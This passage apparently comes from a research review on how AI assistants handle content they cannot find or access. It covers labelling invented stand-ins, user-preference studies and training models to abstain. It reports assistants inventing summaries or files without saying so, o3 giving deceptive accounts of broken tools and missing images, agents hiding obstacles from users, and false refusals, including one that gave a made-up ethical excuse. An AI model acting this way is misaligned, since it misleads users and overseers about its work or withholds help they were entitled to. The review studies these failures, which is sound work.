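Explicit refusals, such as "I cannot browse the internet", appeared in 30.7% of the 450 conversations. The rate was 62.9% when users wanted a picture or other non-text output, but only 25.3% when they wanted something from the web. O'Brien and colleagues suggest the rates differ because a text-only assistant can easily invent a summary but can't easily fake a picture. The rates come from a search for set phrases, so they miss indirect admissions. The models are also several generations old, so the examples are more useful than the percentages.

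False compliance may prolong users' misunderstanding of what an assistant can do. Judging by IP addresses, 18% of the people who assumed the assistant had web access did so in more than one conversation, while nobody repeated a request for non-text output. But the researchers point out that users who received a clear refusal may have stopped using the assistant.

An honest reply can still ask the user for something the assistant can't accept. One user shared two data files through Google Drive links, and the assistant asked for them as attachments. When the user asked how to attach them, it replied that it couldn't process file uploads. It should have asked the user to paste the data into the chat, as some users did on their own when the assistant couldn't open a page. Developers can prevent this mistake by giving the model a list of the inputs their product accepts. O'Brien and colleagues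 also recommend showing users in the interface which common features are absent, because the assistant's own account of its features is unreliable.

The reason a reply gives also matters. In one conversation, the assistant declined to write a program to collect data from a website, saying this was unethical, when the actual obstacle was that it couldn't see the site. A user who believed the ethical explanation would have had no reason to paste in the page's code.

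### Answering part of a request

If a search finds Salt Harbour's year and track list but no picture, the system can still describe the album with those facts and add that it couldn't find the cover. *When the Knowledge Runs Out* (Mohammadi, 2026) describes a small pilot in November 2026 that tested whether models handle such partial gaps correctly.

Each of the 30 cases combined reference material with a three-part question. In one, a student asked whether an overseas degree qualified for a course, what English test score the course required, and whether an average of 70% was enough. Most versions of the material covered only one or two of the three parts and were meant to lead the model to an unsupported conclusion about the rest. Mohammadi ran every case five times with Claude Haiku 4.5 and Llama 3.1 8B, and had a judge model score each part of the answer.

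Without an instruction to stay within the material, Claude Haiku 4.5 made unsupported claims on 71% of the uncovered parts and Llama 3.1 8B on 90%. Mohammadi then added a short instruction to answer only from the material and, where it didn't cover part of the question, to "say so for that part". The rates fell to 0% for Claude and 6% for Llama. Llama also left 7% of the covered parts unanswered, but Claude did not.

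Most of the remaining errors made the material sound more definite than it was. For example, "most programmes require 6.5" became "the score needed is 6.5". The original judge, which was also Claude Haiku 4.5, found unsupported additions in 2% of Claude's answers to covered parts and 8% of Llama's. When Claude Sonnet 5.5 judged the same answers, the figures rose to 17% and 19%.

Newer models have similar trouble. *EverydayBench* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 77 everyday tasks, such as comparing products and planning trips. Even the high-scoring agents lost the most points on research, often because they claimed more than the cited page supported. In a not-found reply, an agent making the same error could write "no picture of the cover exists" when it should write "I found no picture of the cover".

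Mohammadi wrote all the pilot's cases, devised the scoring rules and did the hand checks alone, and in the last check agreed with the original judge on only 20 of 30 parts. The scoring accepted silence about an uncovered part, so the 0% shows that Claude stopped inventing answers, but not that it always told the user about the gap. It also counted a hedged claim as an error, so it would have penalised a labelled stand-in.

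An instruction to report gaps works only if the output has room for the report. Guo, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?*, gave 11 models 200 tasks with an obstacle such as a broken tool or an irrelevant file. Many prompts required a fixed answer format, such as multiple choice. When that requirement was dropped for three models, the share of problems they failed to report fell from 87.5–95% to 47.5–72.5%. Telling the same models not to guess and to report anything unusual also helped, but they still failed to report 25–50% of problems. A form with fields for an album's artist, year and cover should therefore accept "not found" in each field.

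### Keeping the label with the output

The model should label a stand-in file as well as the reply, because the reply stays behind in the chat if the user saves a poster and sends it to a printer. When Guo and colleagues asked agents to download documents that didn't exist, the agents made up a file without disclosing it in 45% of cases on average. GPT-5 also often wrote a file, but it consistently stated that the content was synthetic, which the team counted as honest. They accepted any hint that the content was made up, in either the reply or the file, so the result doesn't show that a later reader would notice the label.

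In a text document, the label should go in the same sentence as the invented detail, because people often copy a sentence without a note at the top of the page. "The cover, which I invented because I couldn't find the original, shows a pier" is clumsy, but someone would have to edit the sentence to remove the warning.

A picture can have a caption, such as "Style invented from the title, not based on the album's artwork". The caption is lost if someone saves only the image, so the system could print the words along the bottom edge of a draft. It can supply a copy without them once the user confirms that an invented style is acceptable.

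A placeholder leaves out the invented content. For drafts with little or no support, OpenAI recommends placeholders or clearly labelled assumptions. In the court filing, the agent could write "[CITATION NOT FOUND: harbour pilots case, need court and year]". The lawyer can search for the brackets before filing, and the gap stays visible if someone copies the paragraph. Placeholders work well for citations, names and figures, but are less useful for a poster's style, because style affects the whole picture rather than one part that could be left blank.

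Code needs similar marks. In one conversation that O'Brien and colleagues describe, the assistant wrote a program for a weather dataset it couldn't open and guessed the column names. When the program failed, the assistant told the user to make sure the columns existed but didn't mention that it had guessed the names. A comment beside each guessed name would have shown the user what to correct.

Labels can also go in a file's metadata, the information stored with the picture. Many image generators attach Content Credentials, a signed record of a file's origin and edits. According to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), screenshots, re-encoding and most uploads remove this record, so its absence doesn't prove anything about where a file came from.

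Two audits tested whether social media platforms use such metadata to label AI-generated content:

- Rijsbosch, Bekavac and colleagues (2026), in *Drowning in AI Slop*, uploaded the output of ten AI tools, with standard origin marks in place, to Instagram, TikTok, X and YouTube. The platforms labelled 61% of the uploads and commonly removed the marks afterwards.
- Indicator's *AI labeling is still very much a work in progress* covers more than 200 images and videos posted to five platforms. LinkedIn and Pinterest did best, at 67%, while Instagram labelled only 15 of 105 images.

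One cause is that platforms read different metadata fields. IPTC, the standards body behind one of these fields, notes in *AI disclosure on social media a work in progress* that Instagram recognised some of Meta AI's images as AI-generated while LinkedIn, TikTok and YouTube did not.

*Media Integrity and Authentication* (2026) reports that watermarks, which are patterns hidden in the picture, withstand more changes than signed metadata and can point back to a record that a website has removed. For text, *On Seeding Watermarks to Detect Verbatim LLM Copy-Paste Responses* (2026) found that invisible characters survived Word, Google Docs, PDF, email and Slack, but X removed them, and some versions of Apple Notes occasionally did too.

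Readers can't see any of these marks without suitable software. The marks also usually record only that AI made the content, so a poster based on the real sleeve would have the same mark as one with an invented pier. The EU's AI Act has required providers of generative AI to add machine-readable marks since August 2026, with four extra months for systems already on the market, but the marks don't have to identify a stand-in. A developer could add "style invented, original not found" to the file's description field. This might stop a later image search from treating the poster as the band's own artwork, but the platform audits didn't test description fields, captions or placeholders. A developer could test them by asking people to crop, forward and print labelled files, then counting how many labels remain.

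## What users prefer

If a system says which cover it could not find, lists its searches and asks for a photo, the user may still wish it had just drawn something. Studies of user preferences measure three things: how people rate replies or choose between them on first reading, how much they trust the system, and how well they perform afterwards, such as whether they catch a mistake. A change that improves one of these can make another worse.

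### Invented answers and refusals

Nahar, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"*, came close to comparing stand-ins with not-found replies. They showed 599 people in the US 18 general-knowledge questions, each with a prewritten reply. Some replies were correct, some were invented and, in most groups, two or four were refusals. People were most satisfied with correct answers, then invented ones, then refusals. On a five-point scale, the reported average for invented answers was about one and a half points higher than for refusals. Yet participants rated the invented answers 0.82 points less accurate than the correct ones, so they had some sense that the invented answers were worse.

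When there were only two refusals, adding a short reason, such as not finding enough relevant information, raised satisfaction with them from 1.23 to 1.91. With four refusals, the rise from 1.24 to 1.41 was not statistically significant.

People disliked the refusals but didn't rate the system as a whole any lower. This is somewhat reassuring for developers who worry that not-found replies will drive users away, though the whole study took only about 17 minutes. But people also judged the system's other answers no more accurate than those of a system that never refused. People who strongly disliked uncertainty did prefer the system that never refused, by 0.41 points, and they were also worse at telling correct answers from invented ones.

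The refusals were much less helpful than a good not-found reply. They read "I'm unable to answer that question", gave at most a brief reason, and never mentioned anything the user could supply. The participants hadn't chosen the questions and didn't need the answers. Someone who owns Salt Harbour might react differently to "send me a photo and I'll draw it".

### Questions and immediate answers

In *Is That Clear?*, Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) had 180 people use an assistant for three everyday decisions each, such as buying earbuds or planning a trip to New York. Half received a recommendation immediately, and half first answered two questions about their preferences. For each person, two of the three recommendations broke a requirement listed on the screen. For example, the assistant recommended a smart lock that would take two weeks to arrive when the user needed it installed within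 one week.

People who answered questions were more satisfied with the assistant than the other group (5.3 out of 7 versus 4.9) and felt it understood their needs better. The groups' trust ratings did not differ significantly. But people who answered questions spent less time reviewing each recommendation (an average of 55 seconds versus 81) and accepted more of the flawed ones unchanged (52% versus 39%).

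Some of the reduced checking saved unnecessary effort, because people who answered questions also accepted more of the correct recommendations (76% compared with 61%). More worryingly, they accepted 60% of recommendations with a mistake in a part of the decision the assistant had asked about, compared with 43% when the mistake was elsewhere. Similarly, a user who has just answered "the folk record" may assume that the poster reflects the right sleeve. Zheng and colleagues suggest that systems do extra checks on the parts of an answer they asked about.

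The experiment doesn't show whether questions lead to better recommendations, because the team decided in advance which recommendations would be flawed. It also used good questions, which participants rated about 8 out of 10 for usefulness. Zheng and colleagues cite earlier work on search in which good clarifying questions improved people's results and poor ones hindered their searches.

### Admitting uncertainty

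In *I'm Not Sure, But…*, Kim and colleagues (2024) tested how people respond when an AI system hedges. They gave 404 people eight difficult yes-or-no medical questions and let them use any resources they liked. Three groups also saw answers from an AI search engine, which were wrong half the time. For two of these groups, a randomly chosen half of the answers began with an expression of uncertainty.

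| What participants saw | Wish to use the system (1–5) | Correct overall | Correct when the AI was right | Correct when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI answers without hedging | 3.25 | 63.9% | 88.5% | 33.0% |
| "I'm not sure, but…" | 2.91 | 72.8% | 90.2% | 47.8% |
| "It's not clear, but…" | 3.36 | 67.9% | 88.7% | 40.1% |
| No AI answers | – | 74.2% | 77.9% | 64.7% |

The first-person wording made people less keen to use the system but improved their answers. Their beliefs about whether the system was trustworthy hardly changed. The impersonal wording didn't make them less keen to use it, but its effect on overall accuracy was smaller and not significant.

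People who saw no AI answers did about as well as the best group that saw them. So when users can look something up and the system's guess is no better than a coin toss, a reply that the content could not be found may be more useful than even a hedged guess. Guesses from a more accurate system would be more valuable.

In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024), 301 people used only a model's explanations to estimate how likely its answers were to be correct. With ordinary explanations, they distinguished right answers from wrong ones only slightly better than chance (an AUROC of 0.59 to 0.60, where 0.5 is chance). The models' internal probabilities scored 0.75 to 0.78. Longer explanations made people more confident but no better at spotting wrong answers. An invented account of an album could likewise seem more credible just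 because it is detailed.

People's estimates improved when the wording matched the model's internal confidence, such as "I am not sure" for an answer with a low probability. Steyvers and colleagues simulated this by selecting responses whose wording happened to match the confidence. But on multiple-choice questions, better estimates didn't lead to more correct answers. Most participants lacked the knowledge to improve on the model, and when they overruled it they were right only 33% of the time.

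Hedging may have helped Kim and colleagues' participants more because they could search the web. A warning is most useful to someone who has another way to find the answer. With Salt Harbour, that might mean owning the cassette or having a friend who does.

More detailed warnings can also backfire. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026) reports an experiment in which showing uncertainty word by word made people agree with the AI more often without helping them detect errors. Showing uncertainty about the relations in an answer made people follow links or search the web less often. Developers should therefore test labels that identify invented details, although "I invented the pier" is much clearer than marking the word "pier" as uncertain.

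### Citations and the appearance of research

A system can make a guess look well researched by adding links. Miroyan, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Search Arena*, collected 12,652 votes from people who typed their own requests, read answers from two anonymous AI systems with web search and picked the better one. The team analysed the votes with a Bradley–Terry model, which estimates the strength of each system from its wins and losses. Adding a feature such as the number of citations gives

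P(A wins) = 1 / (1 + e^−(s_A − s_B + βd))

where s_A and s_B are the strengths of the two systems, d is the rescaled difference in their citation counts, and β is the effect of that difference. For citation count, β was 0.209. If two systems were otherwise equal, one unit of d would raise the chance of winning from 50% to about 55%. Answer length had a larger effect, with a β of 0.334, which would raise it to about 58%.

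For about 800 conversations, the team also used a language model to check whether each cited page supported the claim attached to it. Irrelevant citations had nearly the same β (0.27) as supporting ones (0.29), while citations that contradicted the claim had no significant effect. Users might therefore prefer a description of Salt Harbour with irrelevant links, such as a seaside hotel and a stock photo of a pier, to one with no links.

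These are correlations, and answers with more citations may also have been better in other ways. *News Source Citing Patterns in AI Search Systems* (2025) confirmed the effect of citation count across the full set of votes. In conversations where both answers cited news sources, length still mattered, but the effect of citation count was no longer significant.

*Overreliance on AI in Information-seeking from Video Content* (2026) summarises experiments by Li and Aral (2025) on a representative sample of the US population. References and links significantly increased trust in AI search, even when they were wrong or invented.

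Other experiments found that sources can help people reject wrong answers. *Fostering appropriate reliance on large language models* describes an experiment with 308 people in which explanations increased reliance on both right and wrong answers, but sources reduced reliance on wrong ones. *Linking Event-sequence Data Claims to Analytic Provenance in Chatbots* (2026) reports that people tended to judge incorrect claims less accurate when citations showed the analysis steps and results behind those claims.

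These findings are consistent if sources help people who inspect them but mislead people who only notice that they are there. Many people probably don't inspect them. *The Rise of AI Search* (2026) cites a July 2025 Pew analysis in which people clicked on an ordinary Google result in 8% of visits when they saw an AI summary, compared with 15% when they didn't. This suggests that a summary often ends the search, though it doesn't measure how often people check citations. For a missing album, a thumbnail of the closest match beside the reply would probably help more than a link, because the user could see at once that the match was a hotel.

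### Drafts, options and questions for images

The user studies of image systems described earlier give only indirect evidence about preferences. The study of picture-based questions compared them only with handwritten prompts, so it doesn't show whether people would have preferred a quick draft or four options to choose from. In M R and colleagues' study, people took more than seven minutes to recreate each photograph even with the better questioner, and the match was only slightly closer. Someone making a poster might reasonably decide that this wasn't worth the time.

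Offering several options saves the user from having to describe anything, but it doesn't help if none of them is what the user had in mind. Chen and colleagues point out this weakness in PASTA, an earlier system in which users chose their favourite from a set of pictures. If a system draws four invented covers for the 1991 cassette, the user's choice shows only which wrong cover they find most attractive.

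Chen and colleagues' system has a creativity setting. At the low level it keeps strictly to the request, at the medium level it makes reasonable assumptions, and at the high level it adds details freely. A setting like this could separate casual from professional use. A person making a birthday card loses little from a wrong first draft and may enjoy the surprise, so a high setting with a one-line label seems reasonable. A designer working for the band's record company has to match the real sleeve, and answering a question takes much less time than redoing the job.

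These predictions are based on weighing the drawbacks, not on findings about what people prefer. Occupation may also be a poor guide to what someone wants. Designers often want rough drafts early in a project, while someone making a single poster for a parent's funeral may care a lot about getting it right.

### Why single-turn ratings favour a fluent invention

In a single-turn rating, a person compares two replies to the same request and votes before the conversation continues. If one reply is an attractive poster and the other says the album couldn't be found, a rater who has never seen the album cover can't tell that the poster is wrong. The rater also can't see what a clarifying question would have led to, a problem that training on simulated later turns addresses. Clarifying questions and not-found replies are also usually short and have few citations, whereas winning replies tend to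 be longer and have more citations.

Suppose 10% of raters know the sleeve and reject the invented poster, while 80% of the others prefer it to a not-found reply. The poster then wins 72% of the votes. If half of those who chose it later find out that the style was invented and change their minds, its share falls to 36%. In general, the later share is

a(1 − k)(1 − d)

where k is the share of raters who know the work, a is the share of the others who prefer the invention, and d is the share of its supporters who later discover the mistake and change their vote. With these invented figures, the not-found reply wins once d is above about 31%. Paid raters judging other people's requests would probably know the work even less often, which makes k smaller and the first vote more misleading.

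*RLHS* (2025) describes an experiment in which people used an AI assistant while deciding whether to buy something in a simulated marketplace, rated their satisfaction, and then learned how the purchase had turned out. The first ratings did not correlate significantly with how much the purchase benefited the user when the model was trained on immediate feedback (p = 0.47), but they did when it was trained on simulated hindsight. The non-significant result gives little reason to trust immediate ratings, though it doesn't prove that they are worthless.

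More experience doesn't necessarily correct the problem. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) had people discuss a series of reasoning questions with an assistant. When participants learned the correct answer after each conversation, a consistently accurate assistant persuaded them 67% of the time and a consistently wrong one 21%. Without that feedback, the wrong assistant persuaded them 48% of the time and the accurate one 38%. A user who never sees the real sleeve of Salt Harbour gets no such feedback, no matter how many posters the system makes.

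Raters could answer "I can't tell", but seeing a confident answer may discourage them. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) reports that people were less likely to decline to answer after receiving AI advice, even when the advice was wrong and they had an incentive to be accurate. The effect of seeing a finished result predates chatbots. O'Brien and colleagues cite research in which people writing spreadsheets became more confident simply because the spreadsheet produced values, though nothing indicated whether the values were right.

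### When preferring a draft is reasonable

People may still have good reason to prefer a draft, given the uses for stand-ins described earlier. Nahar and colleagues tested factual answers, which lose most of their value if they are wrong, but much of a concert poster is still usable when its style is invented.

Users also know how annoying they find questions, and developers should be wary of overruling them for their own good. Zheng and colleagues found that people who answered questions checked the recommendations less carefully, which is another reason for caution.

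A preference for a draft doesn't show that users want it unlabeled. The invented answers that Nahar and colleagues tested had no labels, so participants could not choose a labeled version. Kim and colleagues' results suggest that "I'm not sure" makes a system somewhat less appealing, while impersonal wording may avoid that but give a weaker warning. A fair test would show people the same poster with and without the sentence "I couldn't find the cover, so I invented this style", ask which they prefer, and ask again after they had seen the real cover.

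### Comparing all the responses

None of these studies gave people a stand-in, a clarifying question and a not-found reply for the same unfindable work. An experiment that did so could use album sleeves commissioned for the purpose and never put online. Half the participants would receive a printed copy of a sleeve, like someone who owns the cassette, and half would receive only the title. Everyone would then ask for a poster in the album's style and receive, at random, one of four responses:

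- an unlabelled stand-in;
- a labelled stand-in with the same picture;
- a question asking which album they mean or for a photo of the cover;
- a not-found reply that lists the searches and mentions that a photo would help.

The conversation would continue until the participant accepted a poster or gave up. Some participants would make a poster for a party and others for a paying client, to test whether the stakes change which response they prefer. Another set of requests would involve openly fictional albums, so that a system that always asked questions would lose marks for needless ones. A third set would use titles shared by two findable albums, so that asking about the artist could help, which it can't when the sleeve exists only on paper.

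The researchers would measure preference by having people choose between pairs of opening replies. They would measure trust by asking people whether they would rely on the system again and watching whether they checked its next poster. To measure results, they would record the time taken, how many people accepted a poster in the wrong style, and how closely each poster matched the real sleeve. For a single comparison between two groups, about 350 people per group would give an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 40% to 30% in the share who accept a poster in the wrong style. A week later, they would show everyone the real sleeve and have them choose between the replies again. The change in choices would show how far the first choices had overstated the value of the invented poster.

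## Training language models to admit that content is missing

If a developer trains a model on single-turn ratings, raters may score an invented description of an album sleeve higher than an honest "I couldn't find it". Automatic scoring can also reward invention, because many tests give one point for a correct answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know". Guessing can therefore raise a model's score but never lower it.

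### When guessing pays

Suppose a correct answer scores 1, abstaining scores 0 and a wrong answer scores −c. If the chance of being right is p, answering scores on average

p − c(1 − p)

This is above 0 only when

p > c / (1 + c)

Suppose a correct answer scores 1 point, a wrong answer loses c points, and admitting that content is missing scores 0. When c is 0, guessing raises the average score if the model has any chance of being right. That chance must exceed 50% when c is 1, 75% when c is 3, and 90% when c is 9. If a model has a 20% chance of naming the band that made Salt Harbour, a guess gains 0.2 points on average when c is 0 and loses 2.2 when c is 3.

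On the same scale, the invented losses used earlier to compare responses give a c of 14 for a citation in the court filing, 1.5 for an unlabelled poster and below 0 for a labelled one, so no single penalty suits every request.

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, use this threshold to explain why models still invent facts after training meant to stop it. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they reviewed marked answers only as right or wrong and gave no credit for "I don't know". Developers use such scores to choose between versions of a model, so they tend to keep the version that guesses. Adding search doesn't remove the incentive, because guessing still scores better than abstaining whenever the search fails.

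OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports results on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. Without web access, o4-mini got 24% right and 75% wrong, while the small reasoning version of GPT-5 got 22% right and 26% wrong and mostly abstained on the rest. On accuracy alone, o4-mini is ahead, but if each right answer earned a point and each wrong answer lost one, it would score −51 per 100 questions and the GPT-5 model would score −4.

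Accuracy scores can also make a useful fix look harmful. In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) had four leading models answer each SimpleQA question twice and abstain if the two answers disagreed. This lowered the accuracy of Google's Gemini 3 Pro from 0.71 to 0.61, but raised its score from 0.43 to 0.52 under scoring that subtracts 1 point for each wrong answer.

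The two papers also predict which facts a model will invent if developers have not yet trained it as an assistant. For arbitrary facts such as birthdays, they prove that the error rate should be at least roughly the share of facts that appear exactly once in the training text. The proof builds on Alan Turing's method for estimating how much of a population a sample has missed. Many more facts are probably missing from the text if many appear in it only once. If the 1991 cassette appears only in one old fanzine, its track list is one of these rare facts.

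### Objections to the scoring explanation

Kalai and colleagues propose stating the penalty for a wrong answer in each test question, so that a model can guess when there is no penalty and abstain when the penalty is high. The four leading models abstained more as the stated penalty rose, but at penalties of 3 and 9 they all scored below the zero they would have received for never answering.

The penalty seems to have almost no effect on whether smaller models abstain. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, tested twelve versions of four open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. With a stated threshold of 75%, they abstained on 20% of questions. Adding a line that limited the reply to an answer or "I abstain" raised this to 91%. With that line in place, raising the threshold from 50% to 90% changed the abstention rate by less than one percentage point. The wording of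 the reply options affected abstention far more than the threshold did, so a high abstention rate doesn't show that a model is taking its chance of being right into account.

Software outside the model can apply the threshold instead. Moon asked each model in a fresh chat whether its answer was correct, used questions with known answers to convert the response to a probability, and kept only answers whose probability was above the threshold. The share of questions answered fell from 46% at a threshold of 50% to 4% at 90%, as it should. But the conversion didn't always work on other sets of questions. When Moon fitted it on quiz questions and applied it to a different set of factual questions, the result at a 75% threshold was worse than always abstaining.

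A second objection is that developers can train against the incentive. In *Relay-Bench* (2026), a small test of multi-step problems with no reward for abstaining, Claude Opus 4.7 gave fewer final answers than GPT-5.5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro, and only one of them was wrong. Safety filters stopped some of its replies, so the comparison somewhat overstates how often it abstained. Still, the three models behaved very differently under the same scoring, which suggests that benchmark scores are only part of the cause.

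*The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) gives two other explanations. One is a mathematical argument that every language model must make false statements on some inputs. The other is that training on human ratings rewards replies people like. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* counters the first by pointing out that a model can abstain when it is uncertain. Both positions can hold if abstaining doesn't count as an error, although a model that never erred might have to abstain very often.

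Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that their theory doesn't cover prompts whose meaning depends on something the user hasn't mentioned, such as which of three albums called Salt Harbour they want. The theory also treats every reply as correct, wrong or an abstention, so it has no natural way to score a clarifying question or a labelled stand-in.

### How OpenAI trained GPT-5 to report gaps

OpenAI changed the reward itself when it trained gpt-5-thinking, the main reasoning version of GPT-5. A reasoning model writes out its working before it replies. Developers usually train it by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task, receives a score and becomes more likely to repeat whatever scored well. OpenAI gave the model tasks that were partly or wholly impossible and rewarded it for honestly admitting this. It concentrated on situations in which earlier reasoning models had often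 misled users:

- requests with important content removed, such as a question about an image that isn't there;
- tools that OpenAI had disabled or set to return error codes;
- coding tasks with an obstacle the model couldn't overcome, such as no network access or a job too large to finish.

A failed upload of the Salt Harbour sleeve is an example of the first, and an image search that times out is an example of the second. OpenAI compared the trained model with o3, its previous leading reasoning model, and counted an answer as deceptive if it misrepresented the model's reasoning or actions.

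| Test | o3 | gpt-5-thinking |
|---|---|---|
| Deceptive answers about charts, with the images removed | 87% | 9% |
| Deceptive answers when browsing tools were broken | 61% | 11% |
| Deceptive answers on coding tasks | 47% | 17% |
| Unanswerable AbstentionBench questions on which the model abstained | 44% | 53% |

The first test measures much the same failure as the mirage effect. Deceptive answers on that test fell by about nine tenths, while missed abstentions on AbstentionBench, a broad collection of unanswerable questions, fell by only about a sixth. OpenAI doesn't explain the difference, but a likely reason is that some tests resemble the training more closely than others. The training included both removed images and broken tools, which leave an obvious sign, such as an error code. A coding agent may not hit an obstacle until it has done most of the work, and it can still produce code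 that looks finished. Many AbstentionBench questions rest on a false assumption or have no agreed answer, and OpenAI's description of the training doesn't mention either kind.

The new tasks may not account for all of these gains, because the two models differ in other ways. The results also don't include false refusals. A model that replied "no image arrived" to everything would get a perfect score on the chart test, since every image was missing.

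Evidence from ordinary use is more modest. OpenAI ran an automatic monitor on the written reasoning from a large set of conversations representative of real use, and it flagged deception in about 4.8% of o3's responses and 2.1% of those from a near-final version of gpt-5-thinking. OpenAI estimated that 81% of the monitor's flags were correct and that it caught 84% of deceptive responses. These figures cover every type of deception, and most ordinary requests presumably don't refer to missing content.

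### Why reasoning training can reduce abstention

*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) combines 20 datasets with more than 35,000 unanswerable questions. These fall into six groups: unknown answers, false premises, outdated information, subjective questions, missing context and unclear intent. One question asks how much prednisone to give a dog at 5 mg per kilogram without giving the dog's weight. For several mathematics and science datasets, the team took problems with a background passage and deleted everything before the final question. They mainly report recall, which is how often a model abstains when it should.

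Larger models were hardly any better at abstaining than smaller ones. Training for reasoning lowered abstention by 24% on average, though this figure comes from only two reasoning models, each compared with the ordinary model it was built from. Abstention also fell in mathematics, where the reasoning models were more accurate on questions that did have answers. Their written reasoning often included doubts or made-up versions of the missing details, followed by a definite final answer.

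The likely cause is that reasoning training gives credit only for correct answers, which is the case where c is 0, and mostly uses problems that a program can check. Kirichenko and colleagues found some support for this in Tülu 3, a model whose developers published a copy after each stage of training. Abstention generally improved in the early stages, then fell in the last one, which rewarded checkable answers. The exception was questions with missing context, where abstention dropped sharply in the first stage, when the model learned from example replies, perhaps because few of the examples had anything missing.

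The problem persisted in 2026, at least in open models. *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* (Tsvilodub, Höth and colleagues, 2026) compared newer reasoning models with their ordinary versions and found that the reasoning versions were still relatively worse at abstaining than at answering. They usually identified the missing information within the first quarter of their reasoning but carried on regardless. All of them did worse than people, although the people had the easier task of choosing between "answerable" and "not definitively answerable".

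Evidence from commercial models is mixed on whether reasoning reduces abstention. *The Yes-Man Syndrome* (2026) tested models on instructions for robots and found that raising GPT-5.4's reasoning effort made it abstain less. But on AbstentionBench, gpt-5-thinking abstained more than o3, an older reasoning model. Reasoning training doesn't have to reduce abstention if developers also reward the model for noticing missing information.

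Tsvilodub and colleagues tried this on several small models. Their reward depends on the final answer and penalises reasoning that continues after the model has established whether something is missing. Abstention performance improved by 14.7% on average, and the reasoning became 44% shorter. The training and test questions came from the same two benchmarks, so the improvement may be smaller on other kinds of missing content.

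### Abstain-R1: a reward for naming what is missing

In *Abstain-R1* (2026), Zhai, Liang and Kang rewarded a model both for abstaining and for identifying the missing information. They trained Qwen2.5 3B, a small open model, in two stages.

In the first stage, the model learned from about 4,600 examples based on AbstentionBench questions. A larger model, DeepSeek-V3, wrote the reasoning and the reply for each one. When a question had no answer, the reply had to abstain and then name the gap or ask for what was needed. The second stage was reinforcement learning on a set of 50,000 paired problems, sampled so that about 30% were unanswerable. Besides a point for following the required format, the reward was:

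| Model's reply | Answerable problem | Unanswerable problem |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | 1 | – |
| Wrong or invented answer | 0 | 0 |
| "I don't know", with the gap wrongly identified | −1 | 0.3 |
| "I don't know", with the gap correctly identified | – | 1 |

One problem gives an equation for x and asks for x² + y, but never defines y. A model that assumes y = x² and solves the problem scores 0. If it abstains but asks whether the equation for x has only one solution, it scores 0.3. If it abstains and points out that y is undefined, it scores 1. During training, a second small model compared what the model said was missing with a reference answer.

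The training method compares several replies to the same problem and favours those that score above the group's average. Suppose four replies score 1, 0.3, 0 and 0, and the 0.3 is for a vague "I don't know". The average is 0.325, so the model becomes slightly less likely to repeat the vague reply. A vague reply scores above average only when most of the other replies are inventions.

The penalty of −1 keeps the model from abstaining on everything. Suppose the model has a 60% chance of solving a sound problem and an 80% chance of naming the gap in a faulty one. Abstaining then has a higher expected reward than answering only if the problem is at least 65% likely to be faulty. Without the penalty, the threshold falls to 41%.

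The team tested the model on about 2,900 questions. The table shows percentages.

| Model | Correct on answerable questions | False refusals | Abstained on unanswerable questions | Abstained and named the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 3B | 48.8 | 18.8 | 9.4 | 0.6 |
| Qwen2.5 3B with five examples in the prompt | 50.4 | 23.2 | 59.2 | 44.4 |
| Abstain-R1 without the −1 penalty | 46.1 | 36.2 | 82.4 | 63.8 |
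| Abstain-R1 | 57.2 | 20.4 | 68.1 | 55.1 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 77.8 | 10.9 | 58.4 | 50.1 |

Abstain-R1 named the missing information more often than DeepSeek-V3, which is more than 200 times its size. Five examples in the prompt gave the original model most of the same improvement without reinforcement learning, but also caused more false refusals. The special reward for naming missing information also contributed less than its prominence suggests. When the team removed it, the model still named what was missing in 50.2% of cases, probably because it had already learned to from the written training examples. Without those examples, the figure was 8.5%.

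The reward suits a missing attachment better than a request about an obscure work, like the one for Salt Harbour. It treats "I don't know" as a mistake whenever a problem has an answer, even if the model can't find it. The 1991 cassette is real, so a question about its track list has an answer. A model trained with this reward would lose a point for admitting that it didn't recognise the cassette, but lose nothing for inventing five songs.

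An earlier method, *R-Tuning* (2023), handles this case better. It compared a model's own answers with the correct ones, then trained the model to express uncertainty about the questions it got wrong. One version, which learned to refuse those questions instead of answering them, declined nearly all questions in sets designed to be unanswerable. Because the training labels depend on what the model got right, developers need to redo them for each new model. For a system with search, they would also need to check what the search tool can find.

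### False refusals

A false refusal occurs when a model declines a request it could have fulfilled. False refusals are easy to overlook when a test contains only unanswerable questions. If 5 in every 100 requests refer to missing content, as in the earlier example, a model with Abstain-R1's rates would correctly abstain on about 3 of them and wrongly decline about 19 of the other 95. Most everyday requests are easier than the test questions, so a real system should do better.

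Some of these refusals are less harmful than they look, because the model would have answered wrongly. The team also trained a version without any unanswerable problems. It almost never declined an answerable question, and it got 67.5% right and 32.0% wrong, while Abstain-R1 got 57.2% right and 22.4% wrong. Learning to abstain therefore removed about as many correct answers as wrong ones. Abstain-R1 scores clearly worse if wrong answers carry no penalty, almost the same if each loses one point, and much better if each loses three. It could therefore suit a legal assistant but annoy someone who wants help with a quiz.

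Developers can reduce false refusals by training on matched pairs, such as the same question with and without its attachment, as VisTA does for models that work with images. *AgentAbstain* (2026) uses paired tasks for testing, so that a model can't score well by always acting or always declining.

The order of training can also matter. In *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (2026), models that learned to refuse harmful requests before learning to admit ignorance lost much of their general ability and factual accuracy, while models that learned in the opposite order kept both. A developer adding not-found replies to a safety-trained model should therefore check that it still answers ordinary questions.

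### Surface cues and new kinds of gap

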